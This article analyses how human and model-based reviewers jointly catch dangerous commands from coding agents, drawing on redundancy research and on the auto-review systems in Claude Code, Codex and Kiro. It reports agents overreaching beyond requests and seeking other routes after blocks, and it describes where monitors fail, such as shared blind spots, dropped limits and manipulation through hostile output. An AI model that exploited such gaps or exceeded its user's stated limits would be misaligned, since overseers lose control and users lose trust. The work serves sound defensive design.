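Users can also state their limits once rather than in every request. A line such as "never force push" in `CLAUDE.md`, the project's file of standing instructions, guides both the agent and auto mode's reviewer. A separate settings file can describe which servers are trusted and which count as production. For many dangerous actions, the reviewer is supposed to accept only specific consent, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

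## Measuring whether two reviewers miss the same commands

Even when users state their limits, reviewers still approve some dangerous commands, so a harness might ask both a person and a checker and block a command if either objects. Suppose each misses 30% of dangerous commands. The share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0%, if they never miss the same command, to 30%, if they miss exactly the same ones and the second reviewer adds nothing. Multiplying the two rates gives 9%, which is correct only if their misses are independent. Each reviewer catches 70% in all of these cases, so their separate catch rates can't show how much protection the pair gives.

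### A formula for shared misses

Some commands are harder to catch than others, so let *a* be the chance that the person misses a given dangerous command and *b* the chance that the checker misses it. *a* is roughly the share of similar developers who would approve the command at the same prompt. For a model-based checker, *b* is the share of repeated runs in which the model would allow the command. A static checker normally gives the same verdict every time, so *b* is 0 or 1.

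If the two judge separately, the chance that both miss this particular command is *a* × *b*. For a dangerous command picked at random, it is the average of *a* × *b* over all dangerous commands, with common commands counting for more. Let *A* and *B* be the averages of *a* and *b*, which are the two reviewers' overall miss rates. The covariance measures whether *a* and *b* tend to be high for the same commands:

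covariance = average of (*a* − *A*) × (*b* − *B*)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

covariance = average of *ab* − *A* × (average of *b*) − *B* × (average of *a*) + *AB*

The average of *b* is *B* and the average of *a* is *A*, so the last three terms add up to −*AB*. Rearranging gives the formula:

chance that both miss = *A* × *B* + covariance

In an invented example, the person finds 500 dangerous commands easy and another 500 hard. The checker either has the same difficulties or the opposite ones:

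| | Person misses | Checker misses, same difficulties | Checker misses, opposite difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 commands easy for the person | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 commands hard for the person | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| All 1,000 commands | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Commands missed by both | | 130 | 50 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 90 shared misses. The first case has 40 more than that and the second has 40 fewer, which correspond to covariances of +4 and −4 percentage points. Of the 300 commands the person misses in each case, the checker catches 170 in the first and 250 in the second.

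If a harness runs the same model twice, *a* and *b* are equal for every command, and the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which can't be negative. The second run will therefore catch less than multiplying the miss rates would predict, unless every command is equally hard.

### Programs that fail together

The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without communicating and a computer takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Early estimates of the method's benefits assumed that the programs would fail independently.

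Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. In their model, failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. They compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because both are tossed under the same condition each time.

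Even one percentage point can have a large effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each program fails on 1 input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the shared difficulties they assumed, achieving that rate would take 17 programs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

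The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer after rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a line can be in either of two arrangements. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't easily explain them.

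Voting still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. The experiment shows that people who work separately can still fail on the same cases, but it used one fairly small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the tenfold excess of joint failures may not apply elsewhere.

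Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Inputs that are hard for a program developed by one method may be easy for a program developed by another, so the covariance can be negative and the pair can fail together less often than independence predicts. A person and a parser differ more than two programmers do, so there is some reason to hope for a negative covariance. But it could go either way, because some risks, such as lookalike letters, escape only the person, and others, such as a tampered build, escape both.

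### Two ways of finding the same faults

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the theory to a task closer to command review. It used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 others tested how it behaved. For each fault, the share of each group that missed it gives an estimate of *a* or *b*.

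| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Average missed by a code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average missed by a tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Missed by both, from the fault-by-fault results | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The covariance was slightly positive for the first program and negative for the second. In the second program, 15% of the code checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the code checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. Two code checkers would both have missed 25.3% of that program's faults, so replacing one with a tester would help, even though testers were slightly worse on average.

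Even when the covariance is negative, using one method twice may catch more than a mixed pair if that method is much better than the other. The railway results also varied between two programs of the same general kind, so a covariance measured on one set of commands may not hold for another.

### When one reviewer sees the other's answer

The formula assumes that the reviewers judge separately. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines what happens when they don't, in the case of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A clinician is supposed to examine the images before looking at the marks, but the presence or absence of marks may change the clinician's judgement.

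In that case, a single miss rate for the clinician is not enough. For each kind of image, Strigini and colleagues use two, one for when the software marks the cancer and one for when it doesn't. In their invented example, 90% of cancers are easy. Clinicians miss 14% of the easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. They miss 40% of the difficult cancers when the software marks them and 90% when it doesn't. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers would reduce the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%. Difficult cancers are much rarer, but the improvement has more effect because clinicians depend more on the marks to find them.

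Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, measured how the software's wrong output affected clinicians' decisions. They selected 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty clinicians judged the images with the software's output, and 19 others without it.

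| What the software did | Cancers | Caught by clinicians without the output | Caught by clinicians with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

The clinicians who didn't see the software's output tended to miss the same cancers as the software. They missed 32% of all the cancers and the software missed 67%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 21%. Applying the table's percentages to the number of cancers in each row shows that both missed about 29%. For the clinicians who saw the output, the overlap was about 41%. Shared difficulty accounts for the increase from 21% to 29%, and the influence of the output may account for the increase from 29% to 41%.

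Clinicians may have treated an unmarked image as probably healthy. They had used the software before, when it missed far fewer cancers, and some didn't notice that it was doing worse. Clinicians who saw its output also correctly cleared slightly more of the healthy images, 90% compared with 86%. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with their being more reluctant to report cancer.

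The comparison wasn't randomized, because Alberdi and colleagues added the group without the output only after the first group did unexpectedly badly. Six of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. When those six are excluded, clinicians still caught 54% of the unmarked cancers without the output and 33% with it.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used a better comparison, because the same 50 clinicians judged the same 180 cases with and without the software. The original trial found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues divided the results by the difficulty of the cancer and by the clinician's skill, measured with Youden's index. With the software, the 44 less skilled clinicians caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled caught 14.5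 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The second figure is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 3 to 26 points, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data. Even so, an average effect near zero can evidently hide a benefit for some people and harm for others.

### What testers and auto mode both missed

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, in which a dangerous command replaced one prompt in each session, allows a rough calculation for agents' commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. With the two catch totals, these counts determine the whole table:

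| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands. The actual overlap was 110, so the covariance of their misses is positive but just under one percentage point.

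The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). This suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

The catch rate for such commands is uncertain because it rests on only six catches in 116 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, we would expect about 16 catches, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 such studies. But that calculation treats the 1,053 cases as unrelated, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If a few commands account for most of auto mode's misses, the result may depend on something peculiar to those commands.

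Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The gain is small mainly because the testers caught so little. Even if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, the pair would have stopped only about 90.5%. In a pair like this, making people more attentive could help more than reducing the overlap in their misses, provided that people can recognise the danger when they look.

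The testers and auto mode judged the commands separately, so the counts don't show what people would do if the prompt showed that a checker had approved the command, or if they saw only the commands that a checker had marked as uncertain. The mammogram results are a reason to suspect that an approval would make people less careful, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from Anthropic's table.

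### Designing a better test

A proper test would give the same dangerous commands to both reviewers and record their verdicts separately. Several people should judge each command, because one person's mistake doesn't show whether the command is hard to judge. A model-based reviewer can give different verdicts on the same command, so it should also judge each one several times.

Each person should see only a few dangerous commands among many harmless ones, since people are much worse at spotting danger when it is rare. The test therefore needs many people. If 1,053 people each judged one of 50 dangerous commands, about 21 people would judge each command. At the catch rate in Anthropic's study, only about three of the 21 would refuse it, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

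Grouping commands by feature would help. A tester could use groups such as lookalike letters, long pipelines, scripts with hidden effects and targets outside the user's request. With five equal groups, about 210 people would judge commands in each, and about 29 would refuse them. The railway data suggest that groups can be accurate enough. Littlewood and colleagues divided the 16 faults into two kinds, according to whether they involved labels for parts of a train's route:

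| Kind of fault | Missed by a code checker | Missed by a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Involving route labels | 70.4% | 29.2% |
| Other | 33.3% | 54.6% |

The researchers used these four figures and the number of faults of each kind to estimate that a code checker and a tester would both miss 18.8% of the faults. The full fault-by-fault data gave 18.9%. The close match was partly luck, because it depended on how hard a fault was for one method being almost unrelated, within each kind, to how hard it was for the other. If a group of commands mixes very easy and very hard cases, this kind of estimate could greatly understate how many commands both reviewers miss.

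Reporting results by feature would also let a company adjust them for its own mix of commands. For example, a team that works with many outside packages could give more weight to hidden scripts without repeating the whole test. This assumes the miss rates within each group stay the same, which may not hold if a danger becomes so common that people start looking for it.

Few commands will get past a good checker, so a random sample would contain too few of them to show reliably how often people catch them. Alberdi and colleagues therefore included extra cases that the software had missed. If a tester did the same and people judged such commands 500 times, a true catch rate of 5% would give about 25 catches instead of six. The tester would then have to weight these commands by how often they normally occur when calculating overall rates. If the checker is a model, the tester should also rerun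 it on the selected commands, because it will have missed some of them by chance.

The test also needs harmless commands. For hidden effects, these should include safe twins. Where the danger is in the text itself, no exact twin can exist, so the tester needs harmless commands that look as similar as possible. For example, a file name with one swapped letter could be paired with a correctly spelled Russian file name.

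Testing only on dangerous commands makes even a useless second reviewer look valuable. Suppose a checker catches 80% of dangerous commands and blocks 2% of harmless ones. Adding a reviewer who decides by coin toss whether to block each command would raise the catch rate to 90%, because that reviewer would block half of the dangerous commands the checker missed. It would also raise the false-block rate to 51%, so the gap between the two rates would fall from 78 points to 39.

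Overlap between the reviewers helps on harmless commands. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of them, the pair blocks 5% when both block the same commands and 10% when they block entirely different ones. An ideal pair would therefore miss different dangerous commands but wrongly block the same harmless ones. For each group, a tester should publish all four counts separately for dangerous and harmless commands, as in the table for Anthropic's study.

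The tester could measure the effect of advice by randomly assigning some people to see the checker's verdict and others to judge without it. The commands should include some that the checker wrongly approves and some that it wrongly blocks. If people who see the wrong approvals catch fewer of those commands than people who see no verdict, the advice is causing misses that the covariance formula would not predict.

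## Dividing the review between people and checkers

Companies already divide the work without such a test. Some harnesses still require a person to approve every command that no stored rule covers. In others, a checker decides and passes certain cases to a person, or a person approves a plan and a checker reviews the commands that follow. A harness can also hold back the agent's changes until the agent finishes, then submit them for a single review.

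Model-based review has spread quickly. In an April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues classified none of 21 production systems as relying on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Claude Code, Codex and Kiro now all offer a model as the reviewer. Wang and colleagues argued that people remain indispensable because intent can only come from people.

### Three products

The automatic review modes in Claude Code, Codex and Kiro each apply stored rules or a sandbox first, and a model then reviews the remaining commands. Anthropic documents Claude Code's auto mode in the most detail. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent in Codex, and Giri and Raina describe "Approve for me", which Amazon added to Kiro in November 2026.

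| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Kiro's Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most actions that no rule settles, apart from reads and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no rule settles |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, standing instructions and most tool calls, without their output | The user's and agent's messages, relevant tool calls and their output | Not specified in the announcement |
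| What it refuses | Always, sending code or secrets outside; many other actions unless the user names them | Leaks, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security, irreversible destruction | Whatever the model judges unsafe |
| When a person decides | When an ask rule applies, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer route | When an ask rule applies, when the model is unsure, or after three blocked steps in a row |
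| Starting setting | On | Off | Off |

The reviewers differ most in what they see. Codex's reviewer can read the output of earlier commands, which may show who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel, but this also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in the output. It can also look things up with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Claude Code omits command output from its own review requests, but a company can attach facts of its choice to a command's result, and the reviewer treats these as coming from the application. These facts could include a job's owner or an effects report.

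Some refusals don't depend on the model's judgement. A fixed check in Claude Code detects attempts to delete the root or home directory, and no allow rule can approve them. Anthropic says the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

After an ordinary refusal, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. If the refusals continue, Claude Code and Kiro go back to asking the user, while Codex ends the agent's turn. A Codex user can allow one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

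The companies also disagree about which approval mode users should start in. Anthropic made auto mode the default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, advises users to start most tasks with manual approval at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's desktop app now also uses the name "Approve for me" and shows that option in the menu only after the user enables it in the settings.

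### What the companies' figures measure

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

In an illustration using 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 go to an automated reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer route. After the other three, it stops and asks the user. Manual approval would interrupt the user 720 times instead of three.

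These figures measure avoided interruptions, and many of those are due to the sandbox. OpenAI advises companies whose reviewer sees too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first. The 99% is a weak guide to accuracy because the sample consisted of actions that OpenAI's own staff had approved. Some of the remaining 1% may have been dangerous commands that a person had let through. Trębacz and colleagues give careless approval as a reason for building the system.

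The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Yang and colleagues later found that Codex's reviewer caught only 7% when the requests were vague and the limits unstated. So the catch rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated the request and its limits. Neither the 200-fold reduction nor the approval rate reflects this.

Kiro's figures come from a week of use inside Amazon. Stored rules settled around 70% of actions, and the model reviewed the rest. It blocked fewer than 1% of those and sent about 2% to the user, so users were prompted about roughly six in 1,000 of all actions. Neither company reports how well people judged the cases that reached them.

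### Asking a person about the doubtful cases

Yan does report this, for a simulated personal assistant. The August 2026 experiment had 113 participants, including the 34 who approved every action. For another 44, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. All three groups supervised the same 18 actions, including the seven that went beyond the request.

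| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions to the participants for review, and they approved 133. For 56 of the 199, the participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never do such a thing, yet participants approved 24 of those 56.

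The rules' 20-point shortfall against full approval is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from eight to 32 points. The gap between the rules and model screening is less certain, and the six-point gap between screening and full approval could easily be chance. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the weaker protection. Yan suggests showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule would produce, and offering narrower rules, such as one for a single recipient, when users keep approving the same thing.

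The screening model did better than the 53.9% suggests. It passed ten actions to the participants, and these included all seven cases of overreach. The participants then approved 46% of the overreach. Had the harness simply blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overreaching action, along with three of the 11 that the task required:

| Treatment of the ten doubtful actions | *C* | *F* | *C* − *F* |
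|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the participant | 53.9% | 3.1% | 51 points |
| Block them all | 100% | 27.3% | 73 points |

The model made one fixed decision on each of only 18 actions, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. But a checker that refers every doubtful action to a person can lose much of the protection it provides. If an action is irreversible, blocking it and making the user restate the request may be worth the delay.

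These results are hard to compare with shell commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and kept the technical name behind an information icon. A participant asked to approve a $25 airport lounge pass knew what approval would do. A developer first has to work out what a command does, and the experiment didn't test lookalike letters, buried arguments or hidden scripts. The participants also had none of their own money at stake.

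Not every approval was clearly a mistake. Of the participants who reviewed every action by hand, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach and the screened group blocked 60%. People evidently still approved a good deal of unrequested work when it was described in plain language, so translating shell commands better would probably help more with hidden dangers than with overreach.

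### Reviewing the plan or the finished work

When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode. The user judges the purpose of the work from the written plan, and a checker reviews each command. This division works only if the checker receives any limits the user sets.

Auto mode's reviewer treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding on its own that some condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

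Other teams leave most of the human review until the end. Anthropic reports that Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run agents in auto mode and have engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro's agents work overnight and have their pull requests ready by morning. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

A single review at the end suits file changes, because the team can still reject them and one longer reading replaces hundreds of hurried decisions. It comes too late for a leaked key or a deleted cloud database, and these might not appear in the pull request. Even when all the damage is in the files, a reviewer can mistake it for part of the job, as Claude Code did in three of the 11 tasks that Zhong and colleagues staged.

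No published experiment seems to have compared plan approval or final review with command-by-command review on the same work, so a team choosing between them has to rely on narrower results about particular dangers.

### A division by feature

The table below assigns each feature of a command to a first and a second reviewer. "Tested" means someone has measured both catches and false blocks for that kind of reviewer with similar evidence, on commands or agents' actions. "Inferred" means the assignment follows from how the feature works or from studies of something else.

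| Feature | First reviewer and its evidence | Second reviewer and its evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual characters | Static checker: the code points, and names the project already uses | Person: the odd character as a visible code, next to the name it resembles | Both inferred |
| Encoding | Static checker: the text, decoded within fixed limits | Model-based reviewer: the decoded text, its source and the program that will receive it | Both inferred |
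| Chaining | Static checker: the parsed command and a specification of each program | Model-based reviewer: a list of the steps with full paths | First tested on mixed commands; second inferred |
| Aliases and variables | Static checker: definitions and values from the shell that will run the command | Model-based reviewer: the command with each name replaced by what it stands for | Both inferred |
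| Invoked code | Model-based reviewer: an effects report | Person: the effects that the task doesn't explain | First tested; second inferred |
| Purpose and scope | Person: the plan, before work starts, with limits to confirm or add | Model-based reviewer: each command, the stated limits, and facts such as a target's owner | First inferred; second tested |

The person reviews before the checkers only on purpose and scope, and does so before there are any commands to read. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports stating the scope in advance. When requests stated their limits, Claude Code's reviewer approved 8% of overreaching actions instead of 67%, and also blocked fewer authorised ones. But the experiment took those limits from its answer key, and nobody has measured how often people notice that a plan is missing a limit.

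Caper's results on dangerous tasks and their safe counterparts support using a checker for invoked code. The person's part is untested. The person might read only two lines of the report, such as a read of `.env` and an attempted connection to an unfamiliar address.

The evidence for the chained-commands row is indirect, because CARE's main test supports static checking of commands in general, but Liu and colleagues didn't report chained commands separately. That row lists a person in neither column because a parser groups the steps more reliably than a person does, and a tired reader may not reach the last step.

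The harness can often remove the difficulty caused by aliases and variables instead of assigning it to a person or a checker. By default, auto mode blocks a recursive forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value the reviewer can't find in the conversation. The agent can clear the block by rerunning the command with the actual path written out. The agent does the extra work, and any later reviewer can see what the command will delete.

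Speed is another reason for this order. A static check takes milliseconds, so the harness can run it on every command. Kiro's model review takes a median of just under a second. An isolated run takes as long as the command itself, so it makes sense mainly for commands that start code the checker can't account for.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my stale jobs". The agent shows a plan to cancel every job older than a week, and the user adds "only jobs I own". Later the agent proposes a long command that ends by cancelling `job-4812-s`. The static checker separates the command's steps and finds the job's identifier, and the harness looks up its owner. If the owner is a colleague, the model-based reviewer can block the cancellation without involving anyone. If the system has no record of an owner, the harness asks the user whether the job is theirs.

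That last question is better than showing the command and asking for approval, because its answer is a fact the user may know. When neither reviewer can settle a case and the user is unlikely to know the answer either, the harness should refuse anything it can't undo.

### Whether people will read the prompts that remain

A person who sees six prompts a week instead of 600 might lose the habit of checking them, but fewer prompts should also mean less habituation. The reduction could weaken or strengthen the low-prevalence effect, because it can raise or lower the share of prompts that are dangerous.

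Suppose that 1,000 of a million commands are dangerous, and that a checker passes 5,000 commands to people. If 100 of the 5,000 are dangerous, the share has risen from 0.1% to 2%, and people have more reason to look. If the checker has already blocked nearly all the dangerous commands and only five of the 5,000 are dangerous, the share is still 0.1%, so people have fewer commands to read but no more reason to expect a threat. A company can estimate its own share by having experts examine a sample of the commands the checker passes to people.

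Yan's experiment gives some reason for caution. Screening raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, and participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but they didn't block more of the overreach. Overreach was common in both groups, though, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the share rose from 0.1% to 2%. Participants may also have taken longer because the choices were harder, since the model had already dealt with eight of the required actions.

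Threats are rare in airport baggage, so screening software can add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tell the operator whether they caught it. The operator sees threats more often and gets feedback, and the airport can measure the catch rate.

A harness could plant test prompts in the same way. The vendor in Anthropic's study of testers has already used the basic mechanism, swapping the displayed text. In daily use, the harness would reveal the test after the user answered, point out what made the command dangerous, and then ask about the real command.

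A company could learn something even from infrequent tests. If 50 developers each received one a week, the company would have 200 answers after four weeks. With a catch rate near 13.6%, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to compare two prompt designs if the difference is large. The company would learn almost nothing about an individual developer from that person's four answers.

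The tests could increase false alarms, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's laboratory experiments, so a company should also plant harmless lookalikes and count how often people refuse them. People may also learn to recognise the planted examples instead of the dangers they stand for. Varying the tests across the features in the table would make this harder. Mistaking a real threat for a test would do no harm, because the person would refuse it either way.

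Where a checker handles most commands, even one planted prompt a week could make up much of what a person sees. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and, as in OpenAI's illustration, stops three times. One planted prompt would then be a quarter of the prompts the user sees that week. That might keep the user alert, or it might make the prompts feel like a quiz. No published trial seems to have tested planted prompts with feedback in a coding agent, so their benefit there is inferred from other kinds of search.

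### Deferring to the checker

Clinicians who used software to help read mammograms caught fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than clinicians who read without it. Similarly, a person who knows a checker has scanned a command may review it less carefully.

A randomised trial from October 2026 shows how strongly an AI agent can influence experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. Fifty specialists in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code to analyse a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommend whether to extend or end it. A coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, but the participants didn't know this.

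Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Experience and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance.

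Most participants seemed unaware of how far the agent had steered them. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar pattern among estate agents, whose valuations followed manipulated asking prices as closely as students' did, although the estate agents largely denied the influence that the students admitted. A company therefore can't find out whether people defer to a checker by asking them.

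The trial is only partial evidence about permission prompts. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error, whereas approving a disk wipe is. Participants also worked with the agent for about an hour, far longer than people spend on a prompt. Deference does harm mainly where the checker is wrong, and the agent's help was valuable overall. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it.

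A user who defers to the checker loses some time if it wrongly flags a harmless command, but lets a dangerous command run if the checker wrongly marks it as safe. A harness should therefore show warnings but not mark commands as safe. Kiro's example of a prompt after repeated blocks does this, with a warning that the safety check flagged an attempt to print cloud credentials.

Even without the badge, users who are used to warnings may read a missing one as approval. This would seldom come up under the division in the table, since most commands that the checkers clear would run without a prompt. It would still come up when a user has written an ask rule, for example to see every push to a server, because only some of those prompts would carry warnings.

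In such cases the harness could record the person's answer before showing the checker's verdict. The trial's researchers similarly suggest that an agent ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the best case for both sides. Nobody has tested either remedy at a permission prompt. Answering twice would annoy people if it happened often, so recording the person's answer first makes most sense for the few commands whose damage would be permanent.

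### When a model writes the explanation

A prompt could include a model's explanation of what the command does. But if the model has misread the command, its explanation will mislead the person, who will then tend to miss the same commands as the checker. That raises the covariance of their misses and removes much of the benefit of having two reviewers.

CARE's poor results on commands from its own language model suggest that the risk is greater when related models do both jobs. Wang and colleagues add that hostile text that manipulates an agent might also manipulate the model guarding it. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that some participants repeated the agent's arguments almost word for word, so a person could easily adopt a mistaken explanation as their own reason for approving.

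The safest evidence is what a program can compute directly. For the command that listed three project folders and then the home directory, a model that overlooked the tilde might write "Remove old project folders". A program that expands the paths would list `/Users/sam/` as a target. Programs also make mistakes, for instance when a parser interprets a command differently from the shell, but they are less likely to miss the last folder for the same reason as the model.

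Some dangers still need a summary in words, especially those in a large script or a long plan. The harness can put the computed facts first, label the summary as a model's work, and have it written by a different model from the one that proposed the command. It can also keep the explanation short. In most sessions, when auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent only the name of the rule that applied, such as data exfiltration. If the harness showed a person a label like that beside the destination address, the person could check whether the label fits.
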